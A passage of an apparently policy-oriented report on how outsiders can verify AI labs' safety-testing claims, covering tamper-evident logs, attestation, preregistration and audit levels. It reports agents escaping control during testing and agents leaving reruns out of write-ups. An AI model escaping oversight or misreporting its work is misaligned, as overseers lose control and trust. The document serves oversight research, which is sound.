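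California has already had trouble verifying OpenAI's public statements. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the Attorney General's office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about incidents involving its models. The state sued on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

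No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. If the allegations are true, even a state attorney general with subpoenas could not get the raw records quickly, and the office began requesting them only after the damage was done.

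### Report formats: audit cards and STREAM

One proposal for making the documents more informative is the audit card, which states who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* found that most existing evaluation reports left out important parts of this information, including evaluators' conflicts of interest. Readers of METR's reviews would learn from such a card that METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report in October 2026 but had much wider access in November. The card would not reveal an unfavorable result that both the company and the evaluator had left out.

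STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, and supplied a three-page template. Developers following it would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. If a company claimed that its model "does not meaningfully help" people make a toxin but had never compared the model's answers with those of human experts, readers of a report that followed STREAM could see that the claim was weak. A developer could still report one test in full and leave out another that the model failed.

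Neither format includes a log of individual test runs, according to a comparison by Reuel and colleagues. They also found in June 2026 that most such formats were still only proposals. Evaluators would have to re-enter by hand much of the information they had already written in a model card or system card, and forms like these have seldom caught on. A language model could copy the information for them, but anything missing from the card would also be missing from the form.

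### Registering a test in advance

To preregister a test, a developer would give an outsider a dated plan specifying the exact model, the questions, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the score that would count as dangerous. Anyone could later compare the plan with the published report.

This would catch a developer that raised the danger threshold after seeing a bad score, or registered six tests and reported one. It would not catch a badly designed test, because a developer can register an easy one and pass it honestly. A dishonest company could also run the tests privately, then register the version its model had passed. Ava's analysts did something similar when they made "trial injections" of drug samples before the official test.

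AI testers may reasonably object that they can't plan everything. If a model does something strange during testing, they should investigate it even if it isn't in the plan. A registration system can allow this as long as testers record each change to the plan and the reason for it, and also report the original results.

Drug trials routinely use public registration. Reuel and colleagues registered their review of research papers before narrowing 748 candidates to 52. But the blank preregistration fields in their database suggest that the practice has hardly begun in AI evaluation.

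### Logs that outsiders can trust

Most testing software, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, already keeps a log of each run. But the developer stores these logs and can usually edit or delete them.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. It uses a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file almost certainly produces a different code. The program calculates each new code from the latest record and the code before it:

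code for run *n* = hash(code for run *n* − 1, record of run *n*)

Suppose a developer makes 120 runs and sends the final code to an outside evaluator. If someone later deletes run 37, the code for every later run changes, and the final code no longer matches the evaluator's copy. The evaluator has to receive the code soon after the tests, because a developer that holds the only copy could delete the run and recalculate the whole chain.

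Such a log would preserve failed and repeated runs, including reruns like those Epoch AI's agents left out of their write-ups. If it recorded the settings the program used as well as those staff requested, it could also reveal mislabelled runs like those Gray Swan found. It would go a long way toward meeting the ALCOA conditions for honest records. But it would miss runs that staff made on a computer outside the system. An outsider could look for such runs by comparing the log with the company's total computing use, though a small test would be easy to hide among large training jobs. Somebody also has to read the log; Anthropic had kept the transcripts of its January incident all along.

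Hardware attestation is a way to check whether the logged program tested the model that the company named. Some processors have a protected area that calculates a hash of the software and model loaded into it. The chip then signs a statement containing this hash, using a secret key from the manufacturer. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to confirm which program ran, which model it ran on, and what score it produced.

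Attestation would catch a developer that invented a score or tested a safer model than the one it released. To catch the second kind of fraud, the chips that serve customers would also have to produce attestations, so that outsiders could compare the hashes of the tested and released models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran benchmark tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 with attestation. Security researchers have repeatedly broken the hardware protections that attestation relies on, often through physical access to the machine, which a developer has to its own computers.

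Neither technique can show that a company ran the right test. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only in Spanish, a signed record of a test in English will be genuine but won't reveal the problem. When Anthropic's hacking exercises were connected to the real internet by mistake, attestation could have certified that the program ran as configured.

### Levels of audit

Someone with wide access still has to judge whether the tests were suitable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization, including how it uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions.

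AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for the most capable systems. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would give auditors more access to private information. METR's near-employee access at Anthropic later that year seems to be a step toward AAL-2, at least for one kind of risk. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so even a very good audit today could miss a company's determined attempt to mislead the auditors.

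Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, so they could catch an easy test, which the logs and forms would not reveal. They would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, if an audit had concluded that Anthropic's models were safe because its filters were on, that conclusion should have lapsed for any group of users without the filters. This would work only if someone kept checking whether the filters were on.

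| Proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audit cards | Some reports include parts of the information, but the full card is a proposal |
| STREAM | Has a published template, but California's and New York's laws do not require it |
| Preregistration | Routine in drug trials and very rare for AI benchmarks |
| Ordinary run logs | In regular use, under the developer's control |
| Tamper-evident logs | An established technique, but still a proposal for AI safety reports |
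| Hardware attestation | Tried in a prototype |
| AAL-1 audits | Tried |
| AAL-2 audits | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits | Only on paper |

### Costs, secrets and who pays

Cost is a reasonable objection to new forms, especially for small developers. It is a weaker objection to automatic logs, which need little work once the software is running, and to rules that cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The shortage of expert auditors is a harder problem. If every large developer suddenly needs one, inexperienced firms may fill the gap with quick, cheap audits. Illinois has allowed until 2028 for its first audits, two years sooner than California's abandoned plan.

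Companies also have good reasons to keep some records private. A full description of how a model gets around a safety filter could help an attacker, and test questions about biological weapons may be dangerous. Publishing a benchmark's questions also lets developers train on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see confidential material and publish only their conclusions. A few auditors might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Attestation could also prove a score without revealing the questions or the model.

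They also suggest having AI summarize material too sensitive to share directly. This would protect secrets, but an auditor who saw only the summary would have the same trouble noticing omissions as a doctor who reads an AI-written note. The auditor should at least be able to choose some original files at random and compare them with the summary.

Outside auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. New York's new office offers one possible model, because developers will share its costs without choosing its staff. A similar fund could pay auditors assigned by the state, as in Gujarat's reform, but no American state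 has adopted this for AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models or test products, so they might benefit from a requirement for more audits. Their proposal therefore deserves close scrutiny, though they also know the practical difficulties better than most.

The most serious objection is that any of these requirements could become another formality. A company could have a language model write its framework, fill in its audit card and draft its answers to the auditor, who might use a second model to check that nothing was missing. Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger of a "checkbox exercise" and propose a body, modeled on the one that supervises American accounting firms, that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

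Oversight of this kind is not enough if the overseer also reads only paperwork. The firm that certified the factory in Karachi was itself accredited. An overseer of AI auditors could check more than paperwork by rerunning a random sample of their tests and sometimes giving them a model with a known dangerous behavior to see whether they report it.
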